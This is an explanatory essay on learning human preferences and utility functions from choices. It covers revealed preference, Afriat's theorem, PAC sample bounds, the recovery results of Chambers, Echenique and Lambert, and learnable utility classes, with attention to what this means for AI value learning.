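# Inferring human values from behaviour: what learning theory guarantees and where the guarantees stop

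## Choices, preferences and what it means to learn them

To infer human values from behaviour, an observer watches someone shop, answer questions or make a series of decisions, and tries to work out the preferences behind those choices. Economists have studied this problem since the 1930s, mostly using data on purchases. Computer scientists later asked how many choices the observer must see before the inferred preferences also predict choices that nobody has made yet. The answer matters to AI safety researchers because one proposal for making powerful AI systems beneficial is to have them learn what people want and act on it.

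We can infer what someone wants from their behaviour only if we assume how the two are linked. A person who takes the stairs may like the exercise, or may not have noticed the lift. Every theorem in this field therefore assumes a behavioural model (how what an agent wants determines what it does) and a set of candidate preferences, and proves what can be inferred from the data.

### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

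A preference relation ranks options by which one the agent would choose from a pair, allowing for ties. Economists call the relation rational if it covers every pair and is transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. An agent who consistently prefers stale bread to fresh can be rational in this sense.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Suppose someone ranks a flat by the park above a flat by the station, and the station flat above one by the motorway. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking correctly, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Choices without risk reveal only the order of the options, so observing more of them among these three flats cannot show whether the gap between the park and station flats is 1 or 98.

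That changes when the choice involves risk. Suppose the same person must choose between the station flat for certain and a coin toss between the other two, and goes by average utility. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the toss is worth 2, the same as the station flat. With utilities of 100, 2 and 1, it is worth 50.5, so the person prefers the toss.

Some preferences cannot be represented by a utility function. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we cannot assign numbers to the three options so that the preferred option in each pair has the higher number. With infinitely many options, even a transitive ranking can lack a utility function. Suppose a buyer always prefers the basket with more bread and compares apples only when the amounts of bread are equal. The buyer's ranking of all possible baskets is transitive, but no utility function represents it.

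### What purchases reveal

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand directly on consumers' choices. Economists had by then largely stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, which Samuelson wrote had "robbed it of its only possible virtue as an explanation". His approach became known as revealed preference. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, its aim was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left them better off.

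If a buyer takes one basket when another would have cost less, the buyer presumably likes the cheaper one less.

Suppose a shop sells apples and loaves. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and a buyer spends 5 on 1 apple and 2 loaves. Two apples and 1 loaf would have cost 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the buyer spends 5 on 2 apples and 1 loaf, although Monday's basket would have cost 4. On Monday the buyer could have bought Tuesday's basket and still had money for a little more of both goods. If more is better, Monday's basket must therefore have strictly higher utility than Tuesday's. Tuesday's purchase implies the reverse by the same reasoning, so no increasing utility function can explain both purchases.

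The hypothesis that people maximize utility is testable only if the candidate utility functions are restricted in some way, here to increasing ones. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits any set of purchases, since every basket is then as good as every other.

If the buyer swaps the baskets, taking 2 apples and 1 loaf for 4 on Monday and 1 apple and 2 loaves for 4 on Tuesday, neither purchase contradicts the other, because each time the other basket would have cost 5. One utility function that fits is the number of apples times the number of loaves. Among all baskets that cost 4 at Monday's prices, 2 apples and 1 loaf give the largest product, and at Tuesday's prices 1 apple and 2 loaves do.

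A basket is revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. A cycle is a chain of two or more baskets in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Afriat's theorem, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, states that an increasing utility function rationalizes a finite list of purchases exactly when the list contains no cycle. A utility function rationalizes the purchases if, under it, every observed basket was the best the buyer could afford.

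The construction behind the theorem is short enough to do by hand for two purchases. For each purchase $t$, with prices $p_t$ and basket $x_t$, look for a number $u_t$ and a positive weight $\lambda_t$ such that, for every other purchase $s$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

The last factor is the extra cost of basket $s$ over basket $t$ at the prices of purchase $t$. For the first buyer that extra cost is −1 in both directions, so the inequalities require each day's number to be lower than the other's, which is impossible. For the second buyer it is +1 in both directions, and setting both numbers to 0 and both weights to 1 works. These values give a utility function for every possible basket $x$, equal to the smallest value of $u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)$ across the purchases. A basket of $a$ apples and $b$ loaves then has utility $\min(a + 2b,\ 2a + b) -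 4$. Linear programming, a standard method, can quickly run the same check on a long list of purchases.

Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, stress the easily missed condition that the same preference must lie behind every purchase. The first buyer's tastes may have changed overnight, or the buyer may have made a mistake on Tuesday or been shopping for a neighbour. A cycle in the data shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which.

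### From explaining past choices to predicting new ones

Two utility functions, the product $ab$ and the one from Afriat's recipe, perfectly explain the second buyer's two purchases. Suppose an apple costs 1, a loaf costs 4, and the buyer has 8 to spend. The product predicts 4 apples and 1 loaf, while the other function predicts 8 apples and no bread.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, point out that rationalizing is easier than learning, because a learned utility function has to predict future purchases. They assume that prices and budgets come at random from a fixed distribution that the observer doesn't know. A learning method succeeds if, with high probability, it produces a utility function that selects the buyer's actual basket on most new draws from that distribution.

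This is a version of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of learning from examples, which is simplest for questions with two answers. An observer sees someone answer a number of randomly drawn questions of the form "A or B?" and guesses the person's preference relation. The error of the guess is the probability that it gives the wrong answer to a new question from the same source. The tolerated error is ε, and δ is the tolerated probability of exceeding it because the sample was unrepresentative. A set of candidate preferences is learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, some finite number of answers is enough, whichever candidate is the true one and however the questions are distributed.

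Suppose each person has one ideal room temperature and always chooses the option nearer to it. Offered 16 or 18 degrees, a person chooses 16 if their ideal is below 17 and 18 if it is above. Each answer therefore shows which side of the midpoint the ideal is on. After some answers, the observer might know that the ideal lies between 19.5 and 21, and can then predict the answer to any question whose midpoint is outside that interval. The observer can still be wrong about questions whose midpoint is inside it, but if such questions were common, the sample would probably have contained one and the interval would be narrower. The questions the sample leaves open are therefore probably rare, and PAC guarantees rest on this reasoning.

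Learning preferences from choices works because past answers constrain the next one. Learning theorists use shattering to measure how much they do. A set of candidates shatters a list of questions if every possible pattern of answers fits at least one candidate. Consider people who each choose the temperature closer to their ideal. They shatter a single question, since some of them would give each answer, but they cannot shatter two. For example, none of them would choose both 16 over 18 and 22 over 20, because their ideal would have to be below 17 and above 21. Any other pair of questions rules out some pattern in the same way. The VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest list that a set of candidates shatters, so it is 1 in this example.

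*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) extends the central theorem to preferences: a class of preferences is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The class of all rational preference relations has infinite VC dimension, so it is not learnable. The paper also relates VC dimension to falsifiability. An experimenter who asks only questions that a theory shatters cannot falsify that theory, so agreement with the data is no evidence for it.

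If people still have a favourite temperature but their liking can fall away from it in any shape, perhaps steeply on the cold side and gently on the warm side, the VC dimension is infinite. For example, someone whose favourite is 19 might be asked to choose between 18 and 20, then 17 and 21, then 16 and 22. Each of the eight possible patterns of answers fits some shape, and every pattern can still be explained however many wider pairs are added. Basu and Echenique mention these single-peaked preferences as an example with finite VC dimension. They overlook pairs that lie inside one another, but their theorems do not depend on the example.

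For a class of finite VC dimension $d$, the number of answers needed is about

$$m \approx C\,\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the class. With $d = 10$, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the fraction comes to about 1,300. Doubling the dimension nearly doubles the requirement, while making the guarantee ten times more certain adds only a little. The formula describes the best possible learner. Picking any candidate that fits the answers may take somewhat more data.

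All this assumes that the true preference relation is one of the candidates, a condition called realizability. Agnostic learning drops that assumption. The answers need not fit any candidate, and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best one in the class. This takes more data. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the same expression for the agnostic case with ε² in place of ε, which raises the 1,300 answers to 130,000. The guarantee is also weaker. If the best candidate is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, those 130,000 answers guarantee an error of at most about 11 per cent, and more data can bring the guarantee closer to 10 per cent but never below it.

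The amount of data needed varies smoothly between these cases. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives a learner that attains the best possible rate whatever the error of the best candidate, so a class that is only slightly wrong needs only slightly more data. Such formulas are more useful for showing how the requirement scales than for calculating actual sample sizes, since the constant in this bound is 7 × 10⁸.

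A person's preferences might also be definite but missing from the observer's list of candidates. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, where every question has one fixed answer but no candidate gets them all right. The lack of noise reduces the number of answers the observer needs for some classes of candidates, but earlier work by Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner showed that for others the number still grows with 1/ε².

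### Sequences of actions and imperfect choosers

Much of what people do is a series of steps in which each choice changes the ones available later. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each step.

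The agent in this model pursues the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. If the rewards are $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on, the total is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. Let an agent choose between a reward of 6 now and a reward of 10 three steps later. With γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 7.29 and the agent waits. With γ = 0.8 it is worth 5.12 and the agent takes the 6. An observer who sees the agent take the 6 could put it down to impatience or to a low opinion of the later prize. Researchers call the task of inferring a reward function from observed actions inverse reinforcement learning, and ambiguities of this kind run all through it.

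So far every agent has chosen the best option every time. People do not, and a single slip can produce a cycle that no utility function explains. The most common repair is the Boltzmann-rational model, which borrows a formula from statistical physics. It makes better options more likely without making them certain:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta u(A)}}{e^{\beta u(A)} + e^{\beta u(B)}}.$$

Here $u$ is the utility of an option and β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. If A has utility 2 and B has utility 1, the agent chooses A about 73 per cent of the time when β = 1, about 95 per cent when β = 3, and half the time when β = 0. In a Markov decision process the same formula applies to actions, with $u$ replaced by the expected discounted total reward from taking the action and acting optimally from then on.

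Flawless choices without risk reveal only the order of a person's preferences, but Boltzmann-rational choices also reveal the size of the gaps between them. If someone picks A over B in 73 per cent of many repeated trials, the formula implies that β times the difference in utility is about 1. A difference of 2 with β = 0.5 gives the same 73 per cent, so the observer cannot separate the two factors from these trials. The information about gaps comes entirely from the assumed pattern of mistakes. If the person errs in some other way, the observer still gets a number for the gap but cannot tell from the 73 per cent that it is wrong.

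Learning from a Boltzmann-rational person whose utility function is among the candidates falls between the realizable and agnostic cases of learning theory. The person's answers are noisy, so no candidate matches all of them. But the option with higher utility is still the best guess for every pair, and the class contains the rule that makes these guesses. Ben-David and colleagues list this among the standard intermediate assumptions.

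### Four things an observer might want

"Learning someone's preferences" can mean several things, and a guarantee for one of them may be worthless for another.

The least demanding goal is to predict choices. This is all a shop needs to know what its customers will buy next month at prices much like this month's, and it is what PAC learning guarantees. The predictor need not even be a preference relation. The methods that Mathiasen and colleagues list as reaching the optimal rate in the realizable case include a majority vote among three rules that each fit the data. A majority vote among three people with consistent rankings can put A above B, B above C and C above A, and the same can happen with three learned rankings on questions the data did not cover.

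Recovering the preference order is harder, because the observer must be right about every pair, including pairs that rarely or never come up. Even an observer who predicts every purchase perfectly may not recover it. For example, one buyer's utility might be apples plus loaves, and another's apples squared plus loaves squared. Whenever the prices differ, both buyers spend everything on the cheaper good, so they make identical purchases. Yet the first would rather have 2 apples and 2 loaves than 3 apples, and the second would rather have the 3 apples. Polisson and Renou quote Samuelson's 1950 remark that the parts of a preference which ordinary purchases cannot expose are "shrouded in eternal darkness". An observer who could ask the two buyers to choose between those baskets would see the difference, so the limit comes from the kind of data rather than from the preferences.

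An observer who wants a utility function must get the differences in utility between options right, as well as their order. An agent that knows only how the person ranks the flats can pick the best one available, but it cannot decide whether to give up the station flat for an even chance at the park flat. Almost every real decision on someone else's behalf involves a gamble of this sort.

The most demanding aim is a utility function that is safe to optimize in new situations. Suppose a learned function badly overrates one option in ten thousand and is right about the rest. It would do well on almost any test made of ordinary choices. But if a powerful optimizer searches a million options for the one with the highest learned utility, about a hundred of them will be overrated. If any of these scores above the best correctly rated option, the optimizer will choose an overrated one. This is consistent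 with a PAC guarantee, which covers only questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The optimizer instead selects for high learned utility, which makes it more likely to pick overrated options.

Value learning in AI means having a system learn what people want and act on it. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the strongest version, in which the system infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour and maximizes it. A system that imitates people can at best match them. The hope behind value learning is that a system that knows what people care about could achieve more of it than they can. The first three aims are not enough for this, because a system that outperforms people will do things no human has done, and its utility function has to be right in situations where no one has observed human choices.

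Such a system also cannot treat everything people do as what they want, or it will learn their mistakes as wants and then pursue those more capably too. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, its author accepts that the system needs a good model of people's mistakes to do better than they do for themselves.

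## What can be learned without restricting preferences

Suppose an observer assumes only that a person has some transitive ranking, and asks about 20 pairs made up of 40 different options. The answers can form $2^{20}$ patterns, a little over a million, and every one of them fits a ranking that puts the 20 chosen options, in any order, above the 20 rejected ones. Whichever way the person answers a 21st question about two new options, all 21 answers fit some ranking for the same reason. The first 20 answers therefore don't help predict the 21st, and even a million answers about separate pairs wouldn't help predict the next one.

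Transitivity constrains the answers only when the questions form a loop, such as "A or B?", "B or C?", "C or A?". Rankings therefore shatter any list of questions without a loop. With $n$ options, the longest such list has $n - 1$ questions, so the VC dimension is $n - 1$. For ten flats the dimension is 9, and preferences are easy to learn. But a shop that sells 20 goods in quantities from 0 to 9 offers $10^{20}$ baskets, which gives a dimension of $10^{20} - 1$. If quantities vary continuously, the dimension is infinite.

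Assuming that people prefer more to less helps little. It determines the choice when one basket contains more of everything, but we rarely need to ask about those cases. Suppose there are 40 baskets, the first with 1 apple and 40 loaves, the second with 2 apples and 39 loaves, and so on up to 40 apples and 1 loaf. More apples always means fewer loaves, so any ranking of the 40 agrees with some increasing utility function. If we divide the baskets into 20 pairs and ask for a choice from each, all $2^{20}$ patterns of choices are still possible.

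### Purchases that fit any pattern

A purchase carries more information than an answer about one pair, because the buyer chooses one basket over every other affordable one. But even many purchases may not be enough to predict the next. Suppose apples and loaves cost 1 each, and a buyer makes 1,000 visits, each with a different budget between 10 and 11. On each visit the buyer takes either 8 apples or 2 apples and spends the rest on bread. A larger budget always covers the basket bought with a smaller one, but a smaller budget never covers the basket bought with a larger one, so the purchases cannot form a cycle. By Afriat's theorem, some increasing utility function rationalizes them however the buyer switches between 8 and 2. This remains true after another visit with a new budget, so the first 1,000 purchases don't determine whether the buyer will take 8 apples or 2 on that visit.

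The economists Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra proved a general result of this kind in 2006. VC dimension applies to yes-or-no answers, but a purchase is a quantity, so they used a related measure, the fat-shattering dimension. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, describe it as the equivalent of VC dimension for real-valued functions.

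The fat-shattering dimension depends on a margin $\gamma > 0$. A class of functions fat-shatters a list of inputs at this margin if each input can be given a threshold such that, for every way of marking the inputs "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least $\gamma$ above the threshold at each input marked "above" and at least $\gamma$ below it at each input marked "below". The dimension is the size of the largest list that the class fat-shatters. Because of the margin, functions that differ only slightly do not count as making different predictions. In the example, the inputs are budgets, each function gives the number of apples, the threshold is 5 and the margin is 3. The class fat-shatters arbitrarily long lists of budgets, so its dimension at that margin is infinite.

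According to Zadimoghaddam and Roth, Beigman and Vohra concluded that if any monotone utility function is allowed, no algorithm, however slow, can use finitely many purchases to give a non-trivial predictive guarantee that holds for every distribution of prices and budgets. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) state in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* that this holds even if the utility function must also be concave, meaning that extra units bring diminishing returns.

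Beigman and Vohra restored learnability by limiting how abruptly purchases change with the budget. Demand is income-Lipschitz with constant $L$ if changing the budget by some amount changes the basket by at most $L$ times that amount. Suppose the number of apples can change by at most 12 per unit of budget. Going from 8 apples to 2 then requires a budget change of at least half a unit, so demand can switch fully between 8 and 2 at most twice between budgets of 10 and 11. In Gauthier and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, the number of purchases needed when $L$ is known is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated average squared distance between the predicted and actual baskets.

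"Polynomial" can still mean a lot of shopping. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, extend the result to choices that vary smoothly with both prices and income, and give the bound

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln^2\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)\left(\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\ell+1} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right),$$

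where $\ell$ is the number of goods and ε is now the average distance itself. Leaving the logarithms aside, halving the tolerated error multiplies the bound by 32 for two goods and by about 8,000 for ten. The observer also has to know $L$ beforehand, which Gauthier and colleagues admit may be difficult in practice.

The paper mentions in passing that the proof never uses the assumption that the buyer is maximizing anything, and that it works for any choice rule that varies smoothly enough. So smoothness makes prediction possible here, and the bound does not depend on the buyer's rationality.

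### Why a perfect fit may predict nothing

The buyer who switches between 8 apples and 2 faces the same prices on every visit, so Afriat's recipe returns a function that depends only on the total number of items, such as apples plus loaves. Under that function, every basket that uses up the budget is equally good. The function rationalizes all 1,000 purchases, because each was among the best available, but it does not predict how the buyer will split the next budget.

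When prices vary, the recipe generally adds a linear piece to the function for each new purchase. Zadimoghaddam and Roth point out that the function's description is then as long as the data it came from, so the function tends to overfit.

They also draw on a result by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman, who showed that whenever some utility function rationalizes a set of purchases, so does one that is computationally easy to maximize. If a buyer maximizes a utility function that no fast procedure can maximize, an easy function will still fit the buyer's past purchases perfectly, but it can't keep predicting later ones. If it did, maximizing it would be a fast way to maximize the buyer's own function, and by assumption there is none.

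### When every good fit leads to the same answer

Even without strong assumptions about the form of preferences, under broad conditions the observer can pick any preference that fits the answers so far, and the picks will converge to the true one as the answers accumulate.

*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) begins with an example of how this can fail. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and a person always prefers the larger. An experimenter asks about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1, in an order that eventually covers every such pair. She assumes the preference is continuous, meaning that a strict preference between two options survives small enough changes to both. If she had all the answers at once, she would know the whole preference, including at the endpoints, which would have to be ranked consistently with nearby fractions.

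But she only has finitely many answers. Suppose the smallest number she has asked about is 0.001. A utility function that equals 2 at 0, falls to 0 by 0.001, and then climbs steadily to 1 at 1 fits every answer, yet it ranks 0 above 1. A question about a smaller number may rule this function out, but a steeper one will still fit, however many questions she asks.

The error can be larger than one misplaced endpoint. Chambers and colleagues prove that, for any continuous preference a person has over a box of possible baskets, there is a sequence of continuous preferences that converges to complete indifference between all options, even though the $k$-th preference in the sequence fits the person's first $k$ answers perfectly. These preferences could have utility functions that take the right values at the tested options and swing up and down between them. As the tested options get closer together,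 so do the swings, until near any two baskets there are pairs ranked in each order.

So identifying a preference is different from recovering it. A preference is identifiable if it is the only one consistent with unlimited data. Recovering it requires that the preferences fitted to finite data get close to it as the data grow. The person who prefers larger numbers has an identifiable preference, but an experimenter who assumes only that it is continuous may never recover it.

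In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2017), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert give conditions that rule out such failures when people answer without error. The conditions concern the set of options, the candidate preferences and the questions. Baskets of goods and lotteries over a fixed list of prizes both meet the technical requirements on the set of options.

Every candidate preference must be complete, continuous and locally strict. Local strictness means that if $x$ is at least as good as $y$, then arbitrarily close to them there are options $x'$ and $y'$ with $x'$ strictly better than $y'$. This rules out indifference across a whole region of options. Without this condition, complete indifference would fit any answers, just as a constant utility function fits any purchases.

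The class of candidates must also be closed, which means that a sequence of candidates cannot converge to something outside the class. The class of all locally strict preferences is not closed. In the example with numbers, the ever-steeper functions converge to a relation in which 0 ties with everything, while all the other numbers keep their strict order. That relation is not locally strict, even though each of the experimenter's fitted preferences is.

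The questions must be exhaustive, meaning that their options come arbitrarily close to every possible option and every pair of those options eventually appears. If the experimenter skips a region, answers elsewhere generally can't reveal the preferences within it. An experimenter can arrange an exhaustive list, but someone who works from shopping records is limited to the choices available at the prices shoppers happened to face. As Chambers and colleagues note, choices from budgets cannot in general reproduce a comparison between two given baskets.

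Under these conditions, if for each $n$ the experimenter chooses any candidate that fits the first $n$ answers, her choices converge to the person's preference. This means that if the person strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the fitted preferences eventually agree on that pair and on all pairs close enough to it. There is no guarantee for pairs between which the person is indifferent.

The reason this works is easiest to see for monotone preferences, which qualify once the class is set up carefully. Suppose someone strictly prefers 5 apples and 5 loaves to 2 apples and 7 loaves. Eventually the experimenter asks about a slightly worse version of the first basket and a slightly better version of the second, say 4.9 of each against 2.1 apples and 7.1 loaves, and the person still picks the first. Every monotone preference that fits this answer must rank any basket with more than 4.9 of each good above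 any basket with less than 2.1 apples and less than 7.1 loaves, so the one answer settles every comparison between baskets close enough to the original two. A monotone utility function can't fall as the quantities go up, which rules out the wild swings between tested options.

A sequence of transitive, strictly monotone preferences can converge to a relation that is not transitive, so these preferences do not generally form a closed class. Chambers and colleagues instead use a weaker form of transitivity, which admits some candidates that violate full transitivity. The fitted preferences still converge to the person's own preference, so if that is transitive, any violations disappear in the limit.

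The experimenter need not assume that a true preference exists. Chambers and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, either the answers eventually contradict every strictly monotone preference, or the set of such preferences that still fit shrinks towards a single one.

### From the ranking to the numbers

Recovering a utility function is harder than recovering a preference, even when the preference determines the utility function up to a choice of zero point and unit, as on a temperature scale. Preferences do this for someone who judges gambles by their average utility. In *Recovering Utility* (2023), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert argue that this uniqueness, which decision theorists often treat as showing that choices reveal utility, is not enough when the data are finite, and they give a simple counterexample.

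A version of it uses the three flats by the park, the station and the motorway, with true utilities of 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the observer already knows the preference over gambles exactly and only has to assign utilities that represent it. To keep the numbers bounded, she requires their squares to add up to 1. Her second estimate is 0.91, 0.41 and −0.09, her tenth is 0.67, 0.57 and 0.47, and her hundredth is 0.587, 0.577 and 0.567. Each estimate has the flats in the right order, with the station flat halfway between the other two, so they all give the correct ranking of gambles. But the estimates converge to 0.577 for all three flats, which represents complete indifference.

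The utility scale can be fixed using options whose order is known in advance. Chambers and colleagues consider gambles over amounts of money between a fixed minimum and maximum, assume that people prefer more money to less, and set the utility of the minimum to 0 and that of the maximum to 1. They prove that if the fitted preferences converge to the person's preference, the utility functions converge too. The result also covers gambles on events with unknown probabilities, for which it recovers both the utility of money and the rule the person uses to combine the possible outcomes, such as one based on a set of beliefs about how likely each event is.

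The proof works because this scale defines each utility in terms of choices. The utility of 50 is the probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between 50 for certain and a gamble that pays the maximum with probability $p$ and the minimum otherwise. If the fitted preferences converge, these probabilities must converge to the right values. Otherwise the person would be indifferent between two gambles on the same two prizes, even though one is more likely to give the better prize.

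Chambers and colleagues combine this with the convergence of preferences to show that a suitable sequence of pairwise questions recovers the utility function from error-free answers. This version of the result requires the fitted preferences to match the person's ties as well as their strict choices, so the observer must be able to see when the person would have been happy with either option.

Setting the motorway flat to 0 and the park flat to 1 puts the station flat at 0.5 in every estimate, which solves the problem. But the observer has to know which flat this person likes least and which most. With money, the observer already knows this. Chambers and colleagues mention school places as a case where the observer doesn't, because a shared direction of improvement would require all families to agree on which schools are better. People seem to lack that kind of agreement about much of what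 they care about.

### How both kinds of result can be true

Beigman and Vohra's theorem is about PAC learning, where one sample size has to work for every buyer and every distribution of prices and budgets. A convergence theorem guarantees only that, for one person and one sequence of questions, the fitted preferences eventually converge to the person's true preferences. The amount of data needed can therefore depend on the unknown preference, as Gauthier and colleagues (2026) observe.

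Suppose the buyer's budget range, from 10 to 11, is divided into ten equal stripes. The buyer takes 8 apples throughout some stripes and 2 throughout the others, switching over a very narrow range of budgets at each boundary. After 100 visits with random budgets, the observer has almost certainly seen every stripe and can predict most later purchases by copying the visit with the nearest budget. If there are a million stripes, 1,000 visits leave at least 99.9 per cent of them unseen, and what the buyer does in one stripe is no guide to the next. This buyer also becomes predictable, after several million visits. But no number of visits fixed in advance is enough for every buyer, because there is always a possible buyer with too many stripes.

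Each of these buyers has income-Lipschitz demand for some $L$, though with a million stripes $L$ has to exceed six million. In 1978, long before Beigman and Vohra, the economist Andreu Mas-Colell used the same condition, together with a technical one, to prove that preferences fitted to a rich enough sequence of purchases converge to the buyer's true preferences. His result allows $L$ to differ from buyer to buyer, but a sample size that works for every buyer requires a single $L$ that covers them all.

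An observer who bought the wrong basket for the million-stripe buyer would do almost no harm. Stripes this narrow are possible only if a few millionths of extra budget are enough to make the buyer swap 6 apples for 6 loaves, so the buyer is nearly indifferent between the two baskets. Balcan and colleagues would still count the wrong basket as an error, because they treat a prediction as correct only if the predicted basket has exactly the same utility as the best one.

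The distribution of questions also matters. The data contain only these near-ties because the two prices are always equal. If one good were noticeably cheaper, the buyer would buy much more of it, whatever the stripes. According to Gauthier and colleagues, Felix Kubler, Raghav Malhotra and Herakles Polemarchakis have shown that the observer need not know $L$ if prices are spread uniformly, though they give no way to calculate the constants involved.

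If questions about pairs of baskets are spread evenly, monotonicity alone is enough for learning to predict a person's choices. Suppose there are two goods, and the range of each quantity is divided into 100 steps. Each question involves four quantities, so the possible questions fall into 100 million boxes. Take a box in which the person sometimes picks the first basket and sometimes the second. Moving one step up in both quantities of the first basket, and one step down in both quantities of the second, leads to a box where the person always picks the first. The boxes form just under 4 million chains in this direction, and each chain therefore contains at most one box with mixed answers. In at least 96 per cent of the boxes, one answer is enough to predict all the others in the same box. Half a billion evenly spread questions would bring the error down to about 5 per cent, whoever the person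 is.

If every question instead asks the person to trade apples against loaves along a single line, monotonicity doesn't determine any of the answers, and no number of questions is enough for everyone. Even with evenly spread questions, the universal guarantee soon becomes useless as the number of goods grows. With ten goods, the same argument needs about $10^{54}$ boxes.

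## Utility functions that can be learned from purchases

Economists usually avoid these limits by assuming a formula for the utility function, so that the observer only has to learn its parameters. The amount of data needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The guarantees hold only for buyers whose utility has the assumed form, so it matters what each formula leaves out.

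### Four formulas for utility

Balcan and colleagues give results for four classes of utility function. In each formula, $x_j$ is the quantity of good $j$ in the basket and $a_j$ is a number describing the buyer's taste for it.

Linear utility adds up the goods at fixed rates:

$$U(x) = \sum_j a_j x_j.$$

A hiker who buys food only for its calories has linear utility. A box of chocolate adds the same utility whatever else is in the rucksack, and enough crackers can always replace it.

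Separable piecewise-linear concave (SPLC) utility lets the rate fall as the quantity grows:

$$U(x) = \sum_j U_j(x_j).$$

Each $U_j$ consists of straight segments, each less steep than the one before. A household might value its first two loaves of the week at 3 each and any further loaves at 1 each, so three loaves are worth 7. "Separable" means the value of bread doesn't depend on the rest of the basket. This rules out someone who wants butter only when there is bread to put it on.

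Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) utility allows a taste for balance:

$$U(x) = \Big(\sum_j a_j x_j^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1,\ \rho \ne 0.$$

Suppose a cook gives rice and vegetables a weight of 0.5 each, and ρ = 0.5. Four portions of rice alone have utility 1, while two portions of each have utility 2. With ρ = 1 the formula is linear, and lower values of ρ make balance more important. If ρ is negative, a basket without rice has zero utility.

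Leontief utility, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, is for goods that are useful only in fixed proportions:

$$U(x) = \min_j \frac{x_j}{a_j}.$$

Someone who builds bicycles needs one frame and two wheels for each. Three frames and four wheels make two bicycles, and the third frame adds nothing.

### Learning from pairs of goods

Zadimoghaddam and Roth begin with linear utility. Their shop stocks one unit of each good and sells any fraction of it. A buyer with linear utility starts with the good that offers the most value for money, buys all of it, moves on to the next best, and stops when the budget runs out. If the basket contains more of good $i$ than of good $j$, then $a_i/p_i$ must be at least $a_j/p_j$, where $p$ stands for price. Rearranging gives

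$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} \ge \frac{p_i}{p_j},$$

so each purchase compares an unknown ratio of values with a known ratio of prices.

Suppose the hiker values a box of chocolate at 3 and a box of crackers at 2, and can never afford both. The observer doesn't know these values. One day chocolate costs 1.2 times as much as crackers and the hiker buys more chocolate than crackers, so the observer concludes that chocolate is worth at least 1.2 times as much to the hiker. Another day chocolate costs 2.0 times as much and the hiker buys more crackers, so chocolate is worth at most 2.0 times as much.

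If the two boxes then cost the same, the observer can predict that the hiker will buy chocolate, because every value ratio still possible is above 1.0. At a price ratio of 1.4, the observer can't predict the choice, because the value ratio might be 1.3, which would favour crackers, or 1.6, which would favour chocolate. The true ratio is 1.5, so the hiker would buy chocolate, and seeing that purchase would raise the observer's lower bound on the value ratio to 1.4.

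If the hiker could afford both boxes, the observer would learn nothing about the ratio from the purchase, but wouldn't need the ratio to predict that purchase.

With $n$ goods, the algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound for every pair. It then predicts new purchases using any set of values that respects all the bounds, which linear programming can find quickly. Zadimoghaddam and Roth prove that

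$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^2 \ln(n^2/\delta)}{\delta}\right)$$

purchases are enough. Here δ is both the tolerated error on new purchases and the tolerated probability that the sample was unrepresentative.

The proof applies the reasoning from the room-temperature example to each bound separately. For the hiker, the proof uses a band of price ratios just below 1.5, wide enough that a random purchase falls in it and reveals a preference for chocolate with probability $\delta/n^2$. One such purchase moves the lower bound into the band. The probability that none of the $m$ purchases does this is at most $(1-\delta/n^2)^m$, which is no more than $\delta/n^2$ for the $m$ above. There are fewer than $n^2$ bounds, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every bound ends up inside its band. The choice in a new purchase is then uncertain only if some pair's price ratio falls in that pair's remaining gap,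 and the probabilities of this add up to at most $\delta$.

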